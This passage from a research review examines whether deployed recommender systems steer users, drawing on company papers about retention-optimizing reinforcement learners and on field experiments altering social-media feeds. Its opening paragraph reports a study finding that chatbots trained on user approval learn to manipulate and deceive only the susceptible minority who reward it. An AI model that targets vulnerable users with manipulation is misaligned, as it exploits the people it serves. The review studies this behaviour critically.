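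Manipulation may not require most users to be changeable. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trains chatbots by reinforcement learning on the approval of simulated users, some of whom reward manipulative replies. The paper acknowledges that such users are not typical, but considers them plausible in certain minorities and finds that training may still produce chatbots that manipulate only them. The Q-learning recommender of Kasirzadeh and Evans similarly identified its users first and left the centrist alone. If this carries over to feeds, evidence that the average person hardly changes would not rule out steering of the few who do.

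Better simulated users would narrow the gap, but replacing rules with language models is not enough by itself. Researchers often give a simulated user separate traits for what it likes and how long it browses. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) reports that the browsing trait also alters what the simulated user likes, and that this error carries over into measures of satisfaction. Other work builds the effect being studied into the simulated user. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) trains a language model to behave like a short-video user, with an economic model of addiction as its reward, so if a recommender got these users addicted, the result would reflect the theory used to train them.

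There is some evidence that simulated users can be realistic. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) gives its simulated users a daily routine and compares their behaviour with the outcomes of 55 real A/B tests, including tests of food recommendations. This comparison tests how people react to a version of a product, but not how their tastes change over months under a recommender that keeps learning from them. Every result on steering depends on how the simulation models that change.

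## Company papers on what deployed recommenders maximize

Simulated users change in the ways their designers specify. The best public evidence on learning systems that have run on real feeds comes from papers by the companies' engineers, which describe what the system chose, what reward it received and how usage changed in response.

Some of these learners plan over a sequence of recommendations, so training credits each choice with results that also depend on later choices. Others predict a long-term signal for one item at a time, such as whether the user will come back to an item they saved, and rank items by that prediction. Engineers describe both as optimizing for the long term.

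### Bandits, notifications and YouTube's Reinforce

In 2010, researchers at Yahoo published a contextual bandit algorithm that chose which news story to feature on the company's front page for each visitor. Its only reward was a click, and it did not account for the later effects of its choices. They tested it on a log of more than 33 million events and estimated that it would get 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored differences between visitors.

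In 2018 Facebook released Horizon, a software platform for reinforcement learning, which it used to decide whether to send or drop each candidate push notification. The reward counted the person's later activity on Facebook, with a penalty for each notification sent. The system could therefore learn to drop a notification if the person would have opened the app anyway. Deciding only whether to send a notification leaves little room for changing people's tastes, but the aim was to bring them back to Facebook.

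In 2019, Minmin Chen of Google Brain, a research group at Google, and her colleagues described a YouTube recommender that used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to choose from millions of videos. That February, Chen told an artificial intelligence conference that "We can really lead the users towards a different state", in contrast to recommending familiar content. The remark reached a wide audience through a *New York Times* feature about a young man who drifted into far-right videos on YouTube. Ditum (2019), in *How YouTube’s algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers*, called Chen's remark a boast with a dystopian ring and said the algorithm was meant to expand users' tastes so that they would spend more time on the site.

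"State" is also the technical term for the record of what a user has watched, so leading a user to a different state may only mean getting them to watch something unlike their last few videos. If Chen meant this, she was describing what Groff called an introduction. She didn't say in that remark whether introductions or changes of taste produced the extra viewing. The remark does show that the people who built the system saw moving users somewhere new as an advantage over a ranker that predicts the next click.

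YouTube's learner was less far-sighted than its name suggests. It trained on logs from older recommenders, so its engineers had to correct for how those systems chose videos. The standard correction weights each logged choice by the new policy's probability of making it divided by the old policy's probability. If the new policy would pick a video with probability 0.02 and the old one picked it with probability 0.01, the weight is 2. A full correction also multiplies in the weights of all later choices in the session, which makes the estimates very noisy. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chen and colleagues kept only the weight for the current choice. In effect, the learner credited a video with what people went on to watch under the older recommenders, not with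 what they would watch if the new one also made the later choices.

### Kuaishou's reward for coming back

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, has published the clearest case of a learner that plans for retention. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommender trained by reinforcement learning to shorten the time between a user's sessions.

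At each request, eight models predict how the user will react to each candidate video, for example by watching for a long time, liking, commenting or opening the author's page. The learner sets only the weights, eight numbers between 0 and 4, in the sum that ranks the candidates. The user then gets the six videos with the highest scores. On most feeds, engineers or a slow outer loop set such weights for everyone, but this learner sets them anew for each user at each request, based on the user's age, gender, location, past behaviour and reactions during the last three requests.

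When the user leaves the app, the clock starts, and it stops when they open the app again. The learner tries to minimize

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where T₁ is the time until the next session, T₂ the time from that session to the one after, and so on. The discount factor γ is 0.95. Suppose one way of setting the weights brings a user back after 10 hours every time, while another brings them back after 12 hours the first time and after 8 hours from then on. A learner that counted only the next return would choose the first way. At a γ of 0.95, the sums are 200 and 164, so Kuaishou's learner would choose the second and accept a slower return now in exchange for faster ones later.

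Cai and colleagues apply their discount factor of 0.95 only between sessions, so the first request in a session gets as much credit for the user's return as the last. If they also applied it at every request, the return time would lose more than half its weight by the first request of a 15-request session. With discounting only between sessions, a return 13 sessions ahead still has about half the weight of the next one. For someone who opens the app three times a day, that is more than four days away. Cai and colleagues report that 0.95 did better than the other values they tried.

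Return times are noisy because whether people return also depends on things unrelated to the feed. Cai and colleagues therefore divide the actual time by a forecast for that user, so that the learner is judged on whether people come back sooner than expected. To make the forecast, they take a cut-off that 60% of return times fall below, train a model to estimate the user's chance of returning before it, and multiply the cut-off by the chance of returning later. If the cut-off is 10 hours, a user with an 80% chance of returning before it has a forecast of 2 hours, so a return after 3 hours counts as 1.5, slower than expected. A user with a 30% chance has a forecast of 7 hours, so the same return counts as 0.43, faster than expected. They also train separate policies for very active and less active users, so that the active ones do not dominate.

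This learner maximizes watch time and interactions as well as retention. One network estimates future return times and another estimates future watch time and interactions, and training adjusts the weights to lower the first estimate and raise the second. The two estimates count equally in the formula, but watch time is in seconds and the return-time ratio cannot exceed 3, so watch time could outweigh retention unless the engineers rescaled one of them, which Cai and colleagues do not mention.

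The second estimate also includes a bonus for unfamiliar situations. A small network learns to copy the output of a fixed network that reads the user's behaviour history. Its error is larger for histories of a kind it has rarely seen, and that error is added to the reward. The learner therefore has a built-in reason to move users into states it has seldom seen, even if nobody wants users in those particular states. The bonus exists to gather data and shrinks as those states become familiar, so it is not a reward for changing tastes.

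### What the retention learner gained

Cai and colleagues first compared versions of the learner in a simulator built from Kuaishou's logs, scoring each version by the average number of days before a user returns.

| Method | Average days until return |
|---|---|
| Black-box search for fixed weights | 2.036 |
| Simple retention learner, γ = 0 between sessions | 2.001 |
| Simple retention learner, γ = 0.9 between sessions | 1.961 |
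| Full method | 1.892 |

Optimizing for returns beyond the next one accounted for 0.040 days, or about an hour, of the 0.144-day total improvement. The rest came from rewarding the next return at all and from the techniques for handling noise and delay. Even with γ at 0, the learner still credited each request for a return that came hours or days later, so it was not myopic in the ordinary sense.

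In the live test, the company randomly split users into two groups. One group got the learner, and the other got weights chosen by a black-box search, which tries many settings, keeps the best and then tries others near them. After about 100 days, the learner's group opened the app 0.450% more often and had 0.2% more daily users. Its next-day retention was 0.053% higher and its seven-day retention 0.063% higher. Cai and colleagues do not give the group sizes, but they say a change of 0.01% in retention is statistically significant on platforms of this kind.

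These effects are tiny for the individual user but not for the company. *SWIM* (Pu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts Kuaishou's daily users at more than 400 million, and 0.2% of that is 800,000 people. The baseline already included a search over weights, which is itself an outer loop, so the figures measure what sequential learning added to that system, not how much the whole recommender increases return visits.

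### Following the same viewer and author for months

*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Kuaishou system that optimizes over a longer period, but only for the relationship between one viewer and one author. It uses Q-learning, with a step each time the viewer comes across the author in the feed, and the next step may come weeks later. The learner's action is a multiplier that raises or lowers the author's item in the ranking. Its rewards are clicks, substantial views, follows and gifts (virtual presents that viewers pay for during live streams).

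Kuaishou cannot store the full history of every pair, and its engineers could reconstruct consecutive meetings from the logs only 47% of the time. They therefore trained a network to predict the state of the relationship at the next meeting, and use its predictions to fill gaps in the training data. Li and colleagues stress that the learner does not use this network to plan ahead. The learner's forecasts of long-run value are still statistics learned from past meetings.

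From July to October 2024, the company tested the system on live streams in Kwai, a sister app. More than 20 million users, a fifth of the total, received it. Revenue rose by 38.64%, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.43% to 60.31%, while the number of people sending gifts each week rose by only 5.37%. If gifts account for most of the revenue, the average giver spent nearly a third more. An effect concentrated in a small group of paying viewers would be expected if the system had found the users most responsive to it, but also if it had shown keen fans more of the streamers they like.

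A second test, on Kuaishou's main short-video feed in November and December 2024, also covered a fifth of users. Watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. Li and colleagues write that a gain of 0.02% reflects "millions of additional active users", but this cannot be right, because 0.021% of 400 million users is 84,000. Two million extra users would require a base of more than nine billion.

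The simulated results were far larger than the live ones. In a simulator built from Kuaishou data, the learner's sessions lasted 12.9 requests, compared with 2.0 for an ordinary ranker, while its click rate fell from 59% to 50%. Russell's argument requires this trade of clicks for longer sessions, though it can happen without any change in users' tastes. On the real feed, watch time grew by about an eighth of one percent. Part of the gap may be due to a stronger live baseline. Still, the sixfold gain in simulation is very weak evidence of how far a learner of this kind can influence real people.

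### A planner for one session

*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner with a much shorter horizon that engineers built at Pinterest, where people save images and videos. The planner chooses the next video from a set of candidates, and its reward is the predicted probability that the user will save that video. The discount factor is 0.75 per video, so a save ten videos later has about 6% of the weight of an immediate one.

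The recommender learned from simulated sessions instead of experiments on users. The simulator uses the company's existing prediction model, which was trained on 700 million video sessions. After each recommendation, the model predicts whether the user will watch, save, hide or leave, and the simulator adds the predicted reactions to the user's recent history. The numbers that represent the user's interests stay the same throughout the session. The recommender can therefore learn that one video puts someone in the mood for another, but not that a month of such videos would change what the person likes, because the simulator doesn't represent that change.

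The live test covered 40 million users and compared this system with one that ranked videos by the predicted probability of an immediate save. Saves rose by 3.69%, the number of videos watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%, and the number of sessions that lasted for at least ten interactions by 4.71%. The system received no reward for watching. But simulated sessions ended when the model predicted that the user would leave, so the system could collect more reward for saves by delaying that point. It probably learned to lengthen viewing as a means to more saves.

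The 16% gain is partly due to the baseline, a feed that ranks by saves alone and ignores whether people will watch. Working feeds, such as Meta's and X's, combine many predictions. Ben Ayed and colleagues chose this baseline because it uses the same reward as their learner, which isolates the effect of looking ahead. The comparison does not show that the learner would beat a good ordinary feed by anything close to 16%.

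### Predicting a return one item at a time

Other Pinterest engineers decided against reinforcement learning. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) argue that existing methods cannot handle many days of behaviour involving thousands of recommended items. They instead had the ordinary ranker also predict the probability that the user will save a Pin and then look at it again, either on the same day or by tapping on it within the following six days. In the weighted sum, this prediction has 1.27 times the weight of a save.

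Suppose a user has a 0.058 probability of saving one Pin and a 0.002 probability of coming back to it. For a second Pin, the probabilities are 0.050 and 0.010. If we count only these two terms and give a save a weight of 1, the Pins score 0.0605 and 0.0627. The second Pin ranks higher because the user is more likely to come back to it, even though they are less likely to save it. The score doesn't take into account what the ranker will show next.

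The test ran from April 29 to June 26, 2025, with about 12 million users in each group. Saves rose by 0.94%, taps on saved Pins within the week by 1.18% and active users by 0.10%. With the new signal, topics that people were predicted to save and return to, such as beauty, architecture and entertainment, gained more saves than others, while finance, health and quotes tended to lose them. In the company's data, people often save practical material on health or parenting but seldom go back to it. Choosing a signal for retention therefore favoured some subjects over others, possibly without anyone at the company intending it.

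Jiang and colleagues at Pinterest chose the signal because people who soon revisit a saved Pin are active on more days over the next month. They concede that the causation may run the other way, since heavy users would return to their Pins sooner anyway. The live test partly addresses this doubt, because it compared random groups and the number of active users rose.

In July 2026, a larger Pinterest team extended the approach in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026). The team first looked for behaviour that precedes a lasting rise in use. Among people who had been active on at most one day in each of the past two weeks, about 4% went on to be active on at least three days in each of the next two. Saving Pins and moving from one Pin to related ones were associated with such a rise. Browsing many subjects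 lightly was too, but that relationship became negative once the team controlled for how much people had seen.

From these findings they built three signals, and tested each on 1.5% of the traffic on Pinterest's home feed.

- The first rewards a Pin for the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the session, with later ones counting less. The version based on downloads and screenshots raised "successful sessions", which contain at least one meaningful action, by 0.36%. Weekly users rose by 0.1%.
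- The second penalizes Pins that people open and abandon almost at once. Successful sessions rose by 0.16% and time spent by 0.35%.
- The third gives double weight in training to Pins that a user engaged with although they were unlike any of the user's established interests. Time spent rose by 0.15%, and the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of use rose by 0.18%.

The first version of the penalty treated any visit to a Pin shorter than one second as a bad sign. The overall figures for the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were coming back less. The engineers then cut the limit to half a second for these users, and the trend turned positive for both less active and more active users. Wang and colleagues deserve credit for publishing this example of an average gain hiding a loss in one part of the audience.

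### How different the two methods are

The methods differ in what they assume about later choices. Wang and colleagues' first signal is a discounted sum of later rewards, like the return in reinforcement learning. Their ranker learns to predict the sum that followed each Pin when the existing recommender made the later choices. Q-learning instead estimates the sum that would follow if the learner made the best choices from then on.

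Repeated retraining narrows the difference. Once engineers deploy the improved ranker, it produces the logs used to train the next one, which builds on the improvement. Reinforcement learning researchers call this alternation between measuring the current policy and choosing the best action by that measure "policy iteration". Under ideal conditions, it arrives at the best long-run policy. A series of one-item predictors could therefore drift towards a strategy that none of them was trained to find.

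Real feeds are far from those conditions. The forecast is one term among many, the logs cover only what the recommender showed, and the signal stops at the end of a session or a week. But a ranker that engineers keep retraining on such a signal passes the test of Kenton and colleagues, because it would change its choices if the effects of its recommendations over that session or week changed. Dividing recommenders into next-click predictors and true planners leaves out this middle group.

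| System | What it chooses | Reward or signal | How far ahead | Compared with | Size and length of test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, Kuaishou | Eight ranking weights per request | Time to next session, watch time, interactions | Later sessions, discount 0.95 each | Weights from black-box search | Size not stated; over 100 days | App openings +0.450%; next-day retention +0.053% |
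| Li and colleagues, Kwai live streams | Multiplier for each author | Follows and gifts | Later meetings with the same author | Ordinary ranker | Over 20 million treated; July to October 2024 | Revenue +38.64% |
| Li and colleagues, Kuaishou videos | Multiplier for each author | Watching | Later meetings with the same author | Users without the system | 20% of users; November to December 2024 | Watch time +0.131%; weekly retention +0.021% |
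| Ben Ayed and colleagues, Pinterest | Next video | Predicted saves | One session, discount 0.75 per video | Ranking by immediate saves | 40 million users | Watches of 10 seconds or more +15.81%; saves +3.69% |
| Jiang and colleagues, Pinterest | Score for each Pin | Forecast of a save and a revisit | Up to six days | Same ranker without the forecast | 12 million per group; two months | Active users +0.10% |
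| Wang and colleagues, Pinterest | Score for each Pin | Forecast of later saves, downloads and screenshots | Rest of the session | Ranker without the forecast | 1.5% of traffic; three to four weeks | Successful sessions +0.36%; weekly users +0.1% |

The first four rows are planners and the last two are one-item predictors. The planners did not reliably gain more retention than the predictors, and the methods cannot be ranked from this table because the baselines, products and measures differ. The table shows only that companies can raise retention a little with either approach. One-item prediction is appealing because reinforcement learning is hard to run. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes reinforcement learning algorithms as brittle, sensitive to their settings and liable to settle on a poor policy with no outward sign.

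### Whole lists and generative recommenders

Some newer systems score whole lists, unlike X's ranker, which scores each post alone. Pu and colleagues' system at Kuaishou chooses among ready-made lists of six videos. For each position in a list, it estimates the probability that the user will get that far and the reward, such as viewing time, if they do. It multiplies the two for each position and adds up the results to get the list's value.

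Suppose each of the six videos in one list would hold the user for 10 seconds, with a 90% chance that they go on to the next. Each video in another list would hold them for 12 seconds, with a 70% chance. The expected watch time is about 47 seconds for the first list and 35 for the second, so the system picks the first, even though each of its videos would hold the user for less time. This is a form of planning, but it covers only one list. Pu and colleagues train the system on whole sessions, but in live use it adds up rewards only within the six videos, so a list scores no higher for leaving people eager to watch a seventh. Pu and colleagues report higher engagement from the system on Kuaishou.

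Generative recommenders, the kind that Yang and colleagues simulated, can use very large language models and reinforcement learning while still targeting the next reaction, so they are not necessarily closer to agency than other recommenders. Several are in use, and some go through a stage of reinforcement learning. Matveev and colleagues argue that in two of them, OneRec and OxygenREC, this stage trains the generator to agree with an existing ranker, not to maximize long-term reward. In a third, OneRec-Think, which combines recommendation with a language model, they say that this stage mostly directs the model's reasoning towards predicting the next interaction. Wang and colleagues also consider retention hard to optimize in generative recommenders.

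Matveev and colleagues, most of whom work at the Russian company VK, tried to make a music recommender count later rewards as well as immediate ones. They trained it on a public data set with a discount factor of 0.9, rewarding likes and the share of each track that people heard. They kept the correction weights for several later choices as well as the current one. They estimated that this recommender earned more reward over a session than models trained to predict the next track.

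They also let the system look ahead when it recommends. A model of listeners simulates how the user would respond to different continuations, and the system picks the track with the highest predicted return. Unlike Q-learning or REINFORCE, this procedure compares simulated futures before acting, so it is closer to planning in Shah's sense than anything in the table. But the experiment is on old logs, and they use the same kind of model to choose tracks and to estimate the gain from looking further ahead, so the gain would look just as large if the model were wrong about people.

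### What a lift shows

In a randomized test, a lift means that the new recommender changed what people did compared with the old one, but it does not show how. The new system may be better at finding what users already like, or it may have introduced them to something they did not know about, changed their tastes or habits, or found content that is harder to stop watching. Watch time and return visits go up in each case. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, content that is harder to stop watching can lengthen sessions while making people worse off.

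In Kuaishou's retention test, the gain grew slowly for 80 days, jumped between days 80 and 100, and then levelled off for app openings. Cai and colleagues take the growth as evidence that training was working, which is plausible because the system kept learning throughout. But the gain would also rise slowly if people's habit of opening the app gradually strengthened, and the published figures fit either explanation.

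The company could extend such a test by giving the trained learner to a fresh group of users on day 100. If the full gain appeared at once, the learner had improved, whereas if it built up slowly again, the users were changing. The company could also return the original group to the old recommender. An advantage from better matching would soon disappear, while one from changed habits or tastes would last for a while. None of the Kuaishou or Pinterest papers discussed here reports either comparison. Even a lasting difference would not show whether users had acquired a new taste or made a new discovery. To find out, researchers would have to ask them or observe what they choose elsewhere.

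Pinterest's reward for new interests comes closest to an explicit aim of changing users. Wang and colleagues say that retention depends partly on helping people find new uses for the site over time. They found that users engaged with more kinds of content while the recommender was showing them a wider range, but this would happen even if their interests had not changed. If their interests did broaden, many users might welcome it. The problem Carroll and colleagues raise, how to decide which changes count as safe, would then apply to a real product.

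Averages also don't show who was affected. The 0.021% rise in weekly retention at Kuaishou is at most one more returning person in about 4,800. It could be the net result of many small gains and losses, or of a strong effect on a few people. Pinterest's failed first launch shows that a metric can rise for one group and fall for another, and the figures for live-stream gifts suggest that a small group can produce much of a gain.

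In these papers, engineers test their own companies' products. They chose the baselines and measures, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests. Companies also have little reason to publish failed experiments. The reported gains are therefore probably less typical than they look. The descriptions of what the learner was rewarded for are less likely to be distorted, because the engineers present the reward as an achievement.

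The papers' terms need to be read with more caution than their calculations. Li and colleagues measure "user satisfaction" by session length, watch time and click rate, and Ben Ayed and colleagues use "satisfaction" to mean watching and saving. Some tests look at signs of displeasure, and Wang and colleagues found that people hid and reported fewer Pins under the revised penalty. Ben Ayed and colleagues say that diversity did not change. None of the tests measures mood, sleep, beliefs or whether people were later glad of the time they had spent. The papers are therefore good evidence that some deployed learners receive credit for bringing people back, but they tell us little about how this affects those people.

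## Experiments and audits with real users

Kuaishou and Pinterest tested whether people came back, but not how the feed affected their moods or opinions. Academic researchers have studied moods and opinions through field experiments and audits. In a field experiment, they change the feed of randomly chosen volunteers on a real platform and compare them with volunteers whose feed stays the same. In an audit, they record what a recommender shows to volunteers or automated accounts and compare it with what another method would have shown. Unlike an audit, a field experiment can show that the feed changed people.

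### What engagement ranking promotes

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed people with those they would have seen in a reverse-chronological feed, which lists the newest posts first. The ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side. The journal version (2025) reports that users said this content made them feel worse. Users also did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, they reacted to things they did not want more of.

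Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may also reinforce echo chambers, probably because many people say they want tweets from their own side. The audit recorded reactions to particular tweets without changing anyone's feed, so it can't show whether the bad feeling lasted.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports data from a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts participants would have seen in X's algorithmic feed and in its chronological one. In 2023, the average post had 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed and 2,781 in the chronological feed. Posts from news organizations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed, and posts from political activists 27% more often. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic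 feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was only about one percentage point higher in the algorithmic feed. The extension recorded the posts but not how the algorithm chose them, so it is unclear from these figures whether the feed favored conservative posts because of predicted engagement or because of a rule that someone at the company wrote.

### Switching the algorithm off and on

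During the 2020 US election campaign, academics working with Meta moved a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports that these users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook.

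Participants' political attitudes did not detectably change. Two other experiments in the same project reduced reshared content and content from like-minded sources. Neither changed political attitudes, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, a Niskanen Center interview with Andy Guess. Many readers took these results to mean that the algorithm is not responsible for political division.

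Gauthier and colleagues questioned whether switching an algorithm off tests the same thing as switching it on. X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers didn't need the company's help. In the summer of 2023 they recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each one to a feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the trial, 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could run two experiments, one on people who started using the algorithm and one on people who stopped. The final survey had 4,965 respondents.

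The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally differ. An effect of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the ranking to above about 55% of people.

| Outcome | Chronological users switched to the algorithm | Algorithm users switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
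| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Before statistical adjustment, 41% of the people who switched to the algorithmic feed had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Republicans and independents appear to account for most of the change, while Democrats' views hardly moved, although the sample was too small to test the difference between parties reliably.

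Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference between the two columns by the accounts people follow. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. Their chronological feeds, which contain only posts from accounts they follow, then had about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had not switched. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the same accounts. If this explanation is right, the Meta trial found no change in attitudes because its participants had already used the algorithm for years, and their chronological feeds still included accounts it had introduced them to. The same mechanism might also explain why a 2018 experiment that took people off Facebook altogether reduced polarization.

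This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it directly. No participant moved onto the algorithm and then back, which would have shown how much of the change in opinion lasts. The people who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and heavier users of X. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to correct for these differences and got the same results, but they acknowledge that people who choose their own settings may differ in ways the surveys did not record, such as a desire for control. The first column may therefore not apply to users who never left the default feed.

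If the explanation is correct, a recommender can affect people for a long time even if its learning algorithm optimizes only for the near future. A next-click ranker shows a user an activist's post because the post is likely to get a reaction. The user follows the activist and then keeps getting similar posts from followed accounts, whatever the ranker does. This is an introduction in Groff's sense, since the user discovers an account, but it was followed by a change in opinion about a war. Groff's distinction between introductions and changed preferences is therefore less clear in practice than in theory.

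The result supports only part of Russell's claim that feeds make people more extreme in order to predict them better. Opinions shifted, but in one political direction. Hostility between the parties did not rise, and nobody measured whether the participants became more predictable.

### Changing the order of the posts

Switching from a ranked feed to a chronological one changes many things at once, including how popular, political and recent the posts are. Two newer experiments kept the platform's ranking but used a browser extension to rearrange one kind of content before the feed appeared on screen.

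*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X in the summer before the 2024 US election. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to supporters of the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. It classified posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes as hostile. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

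The researchers ran two experiments at the same time, each with its own control group that saw an unaltered feed. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the treated group's feed. In the other, with 529 people, it added about eleven hostile posts a day to the treated group's feed. Everyone used the ordinary feed for three days, and the treated groups then used the altered one for seven.

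The survey measured affective polarization, or hostility between parties, by asking people how warmly they felt towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and people who had seen more were 2.5 points colder than theirs. Answers to questions inside the feed showed faster effects. Anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 in the group that saw less hostility and rose by about 5 in the group that saw more, and sadness moved in the same directions.

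These results support rating feeds high on directness of impact, because participants' moods could change without them clicking on, sharing or replying to anything. A program rearranged the posts without a person approving the new order, and 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

It is much less clear how long the effect lasted. Piccardi and colleagues equate the change in warmth with roughly three years of the long-run rise in partisan hostility in the United States. That comparison describes only the size of the change, because they measured it one day after a week of treatment. The effects on anger and sadness no longer appeared in the final survey, and the researchers think they were probably short-lived. That survey was also less precise, because it asked people to recall their emotions over a whole week on a five-point scale.

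The larger change in exposure to hostile posts also did not produce a larger change in warmth. One group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group and the other saw 23% more, yet warmth shifted by about the same amount in both. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real difference, since the plausible range for the first group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points.

The two versions of the study differ on whether hostility increases engagement. The 2024 preprint found that reranking had no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes. The published version is *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). ScienceBlog and The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* both report from it that people who saw less hostility spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts. The preprint also found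 that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If that holds generally, an engagement ranker could promote hostility mainly as a by-product of promoting political posts.

### Six months on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer and larger experiment. Their extension took the top 30 to 50 items that Facebook, X or Reddit had selected and sent them to the researchers' server, which could reorder, delete or add posts. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 desktop users had either the ordinary feed or one of five alternatives:

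- one raised posts that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned;
- one did the same and also lowered insults, attacks and moral outrage;
- one replaced political posts with posts that contradicted stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans;
- one replaced them with political posts that a language model expected both sides to value;
- one added news from 95 credible outlets of varied political leanings.

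On average, the five alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 points out of 100. An index that also covered willingness to be friends with people from the other party changed by 0.027 standard deviations. People became a little warmer towards the other party and a little cooler towards their own. The alternatives had no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for political violence.

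The effect on polarization is small enough that it could be due to chance. Stray and colleagues named ten main outcomes in advance, and with ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one looks significant by luck is about 40%. They cite as support that all five alternatives reduced polarization, but the five shared one control group, and an unlucky control group would have made them all look good. Agreement with other experiments is better evidence. Piccardi and colleagues found a change of similar size, and an earlier study that asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other political side found a change of about one point.

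Stray and colleagues suggest that the effects they measured had settled, because companies have found that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. But the last survey was done while the altered feeds were still running, so it could not show whether any effects would last after those feeds stopped. Only 3,739 people answered it, although the researchers found no significant difference between those who dropped out and those who stayed.

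The feeds reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. The fall on Facebook would be expected if its ranking already maximized time and outsiders disturbed it. The rise on X is hard to reconcile with a system that maximizes time well, since outsiders designed the alternatives and four of the five appeared to make people stay longer. The fifth, which replaced political posts with ones that both sides were expected to value, reduced time on X. A far-sighted system might reduce time now to increase it later, but this trial lasted six months, far longer than the few days that Kuaishou's retention learner weights most heavily. More likely, X's ranker targets something other than desktop time, or maximizes desktop time imperfectly.

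People reported slightly worse experiences with the altered feeds, mainly because of the added news and the posts that contradicted stereotypes. Adding news was also one of the two alternatives that reduced polarization most. A company that judged its feed by user satisfaction could therefore reject a change that makes its users less hostile to each other.

In these experiments, the platform's own system still selected the posts, and outsiders can only guess what it was maximizing. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a study that avoids this problem because the researchers built all three feeds themselves. One imitated the engagement ranking of X and Meta, one was chronological, and one ranked toxic posts and posts from the most prolific accounts lower. Over two months and about 20 million posts, the third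 feed exposed people to less toxic content without reducing their enjoyment.

### Why time changes more easily than opinion

In the Meta trial, a new feed cut the time people spent but did not change their attitudes. People decide whether to keep scrolling dozens of times a day, based on the posts in front of them. Their opinions about a political party come from family, friends, television and years of experience, to which a few weeks of different posts add little. Gauthier and colleagues found that opinions on the investigations into Trump changed but party loyalties did not. They suggest that partisanship is particularly rigid, while views on current events are easier to move.

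Changing a feed can also push opinion in opposite directions. Meta's chronological feed showed Facebook users more untrustworthy content but less uncivil content, which could have opposite effects on how they felt about the other party. If those effects cancelled out, an experiment that measured only the total would show no change.

Attitudes are also harder to measure. A platform or an extension logs time by the minute, but researchers learn about attitudes from a few survey answers, which vary for many reasons. Suppose a new ranking shifts an attitude by 0.03 standard deviations, about what Stray and colleagues found. An experiment that compared only people's final answers would need roughly 17,000 people in each group to detect this shift in four trials out of five. If the researchers also ask the question before the trial, and the two answers have a correlation of 0.9, they need about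 3,300 per group. A null result from a smaller trial therefore rules out a large average effect, but not a small one or a large effect on a few people.

### Habit and self-control

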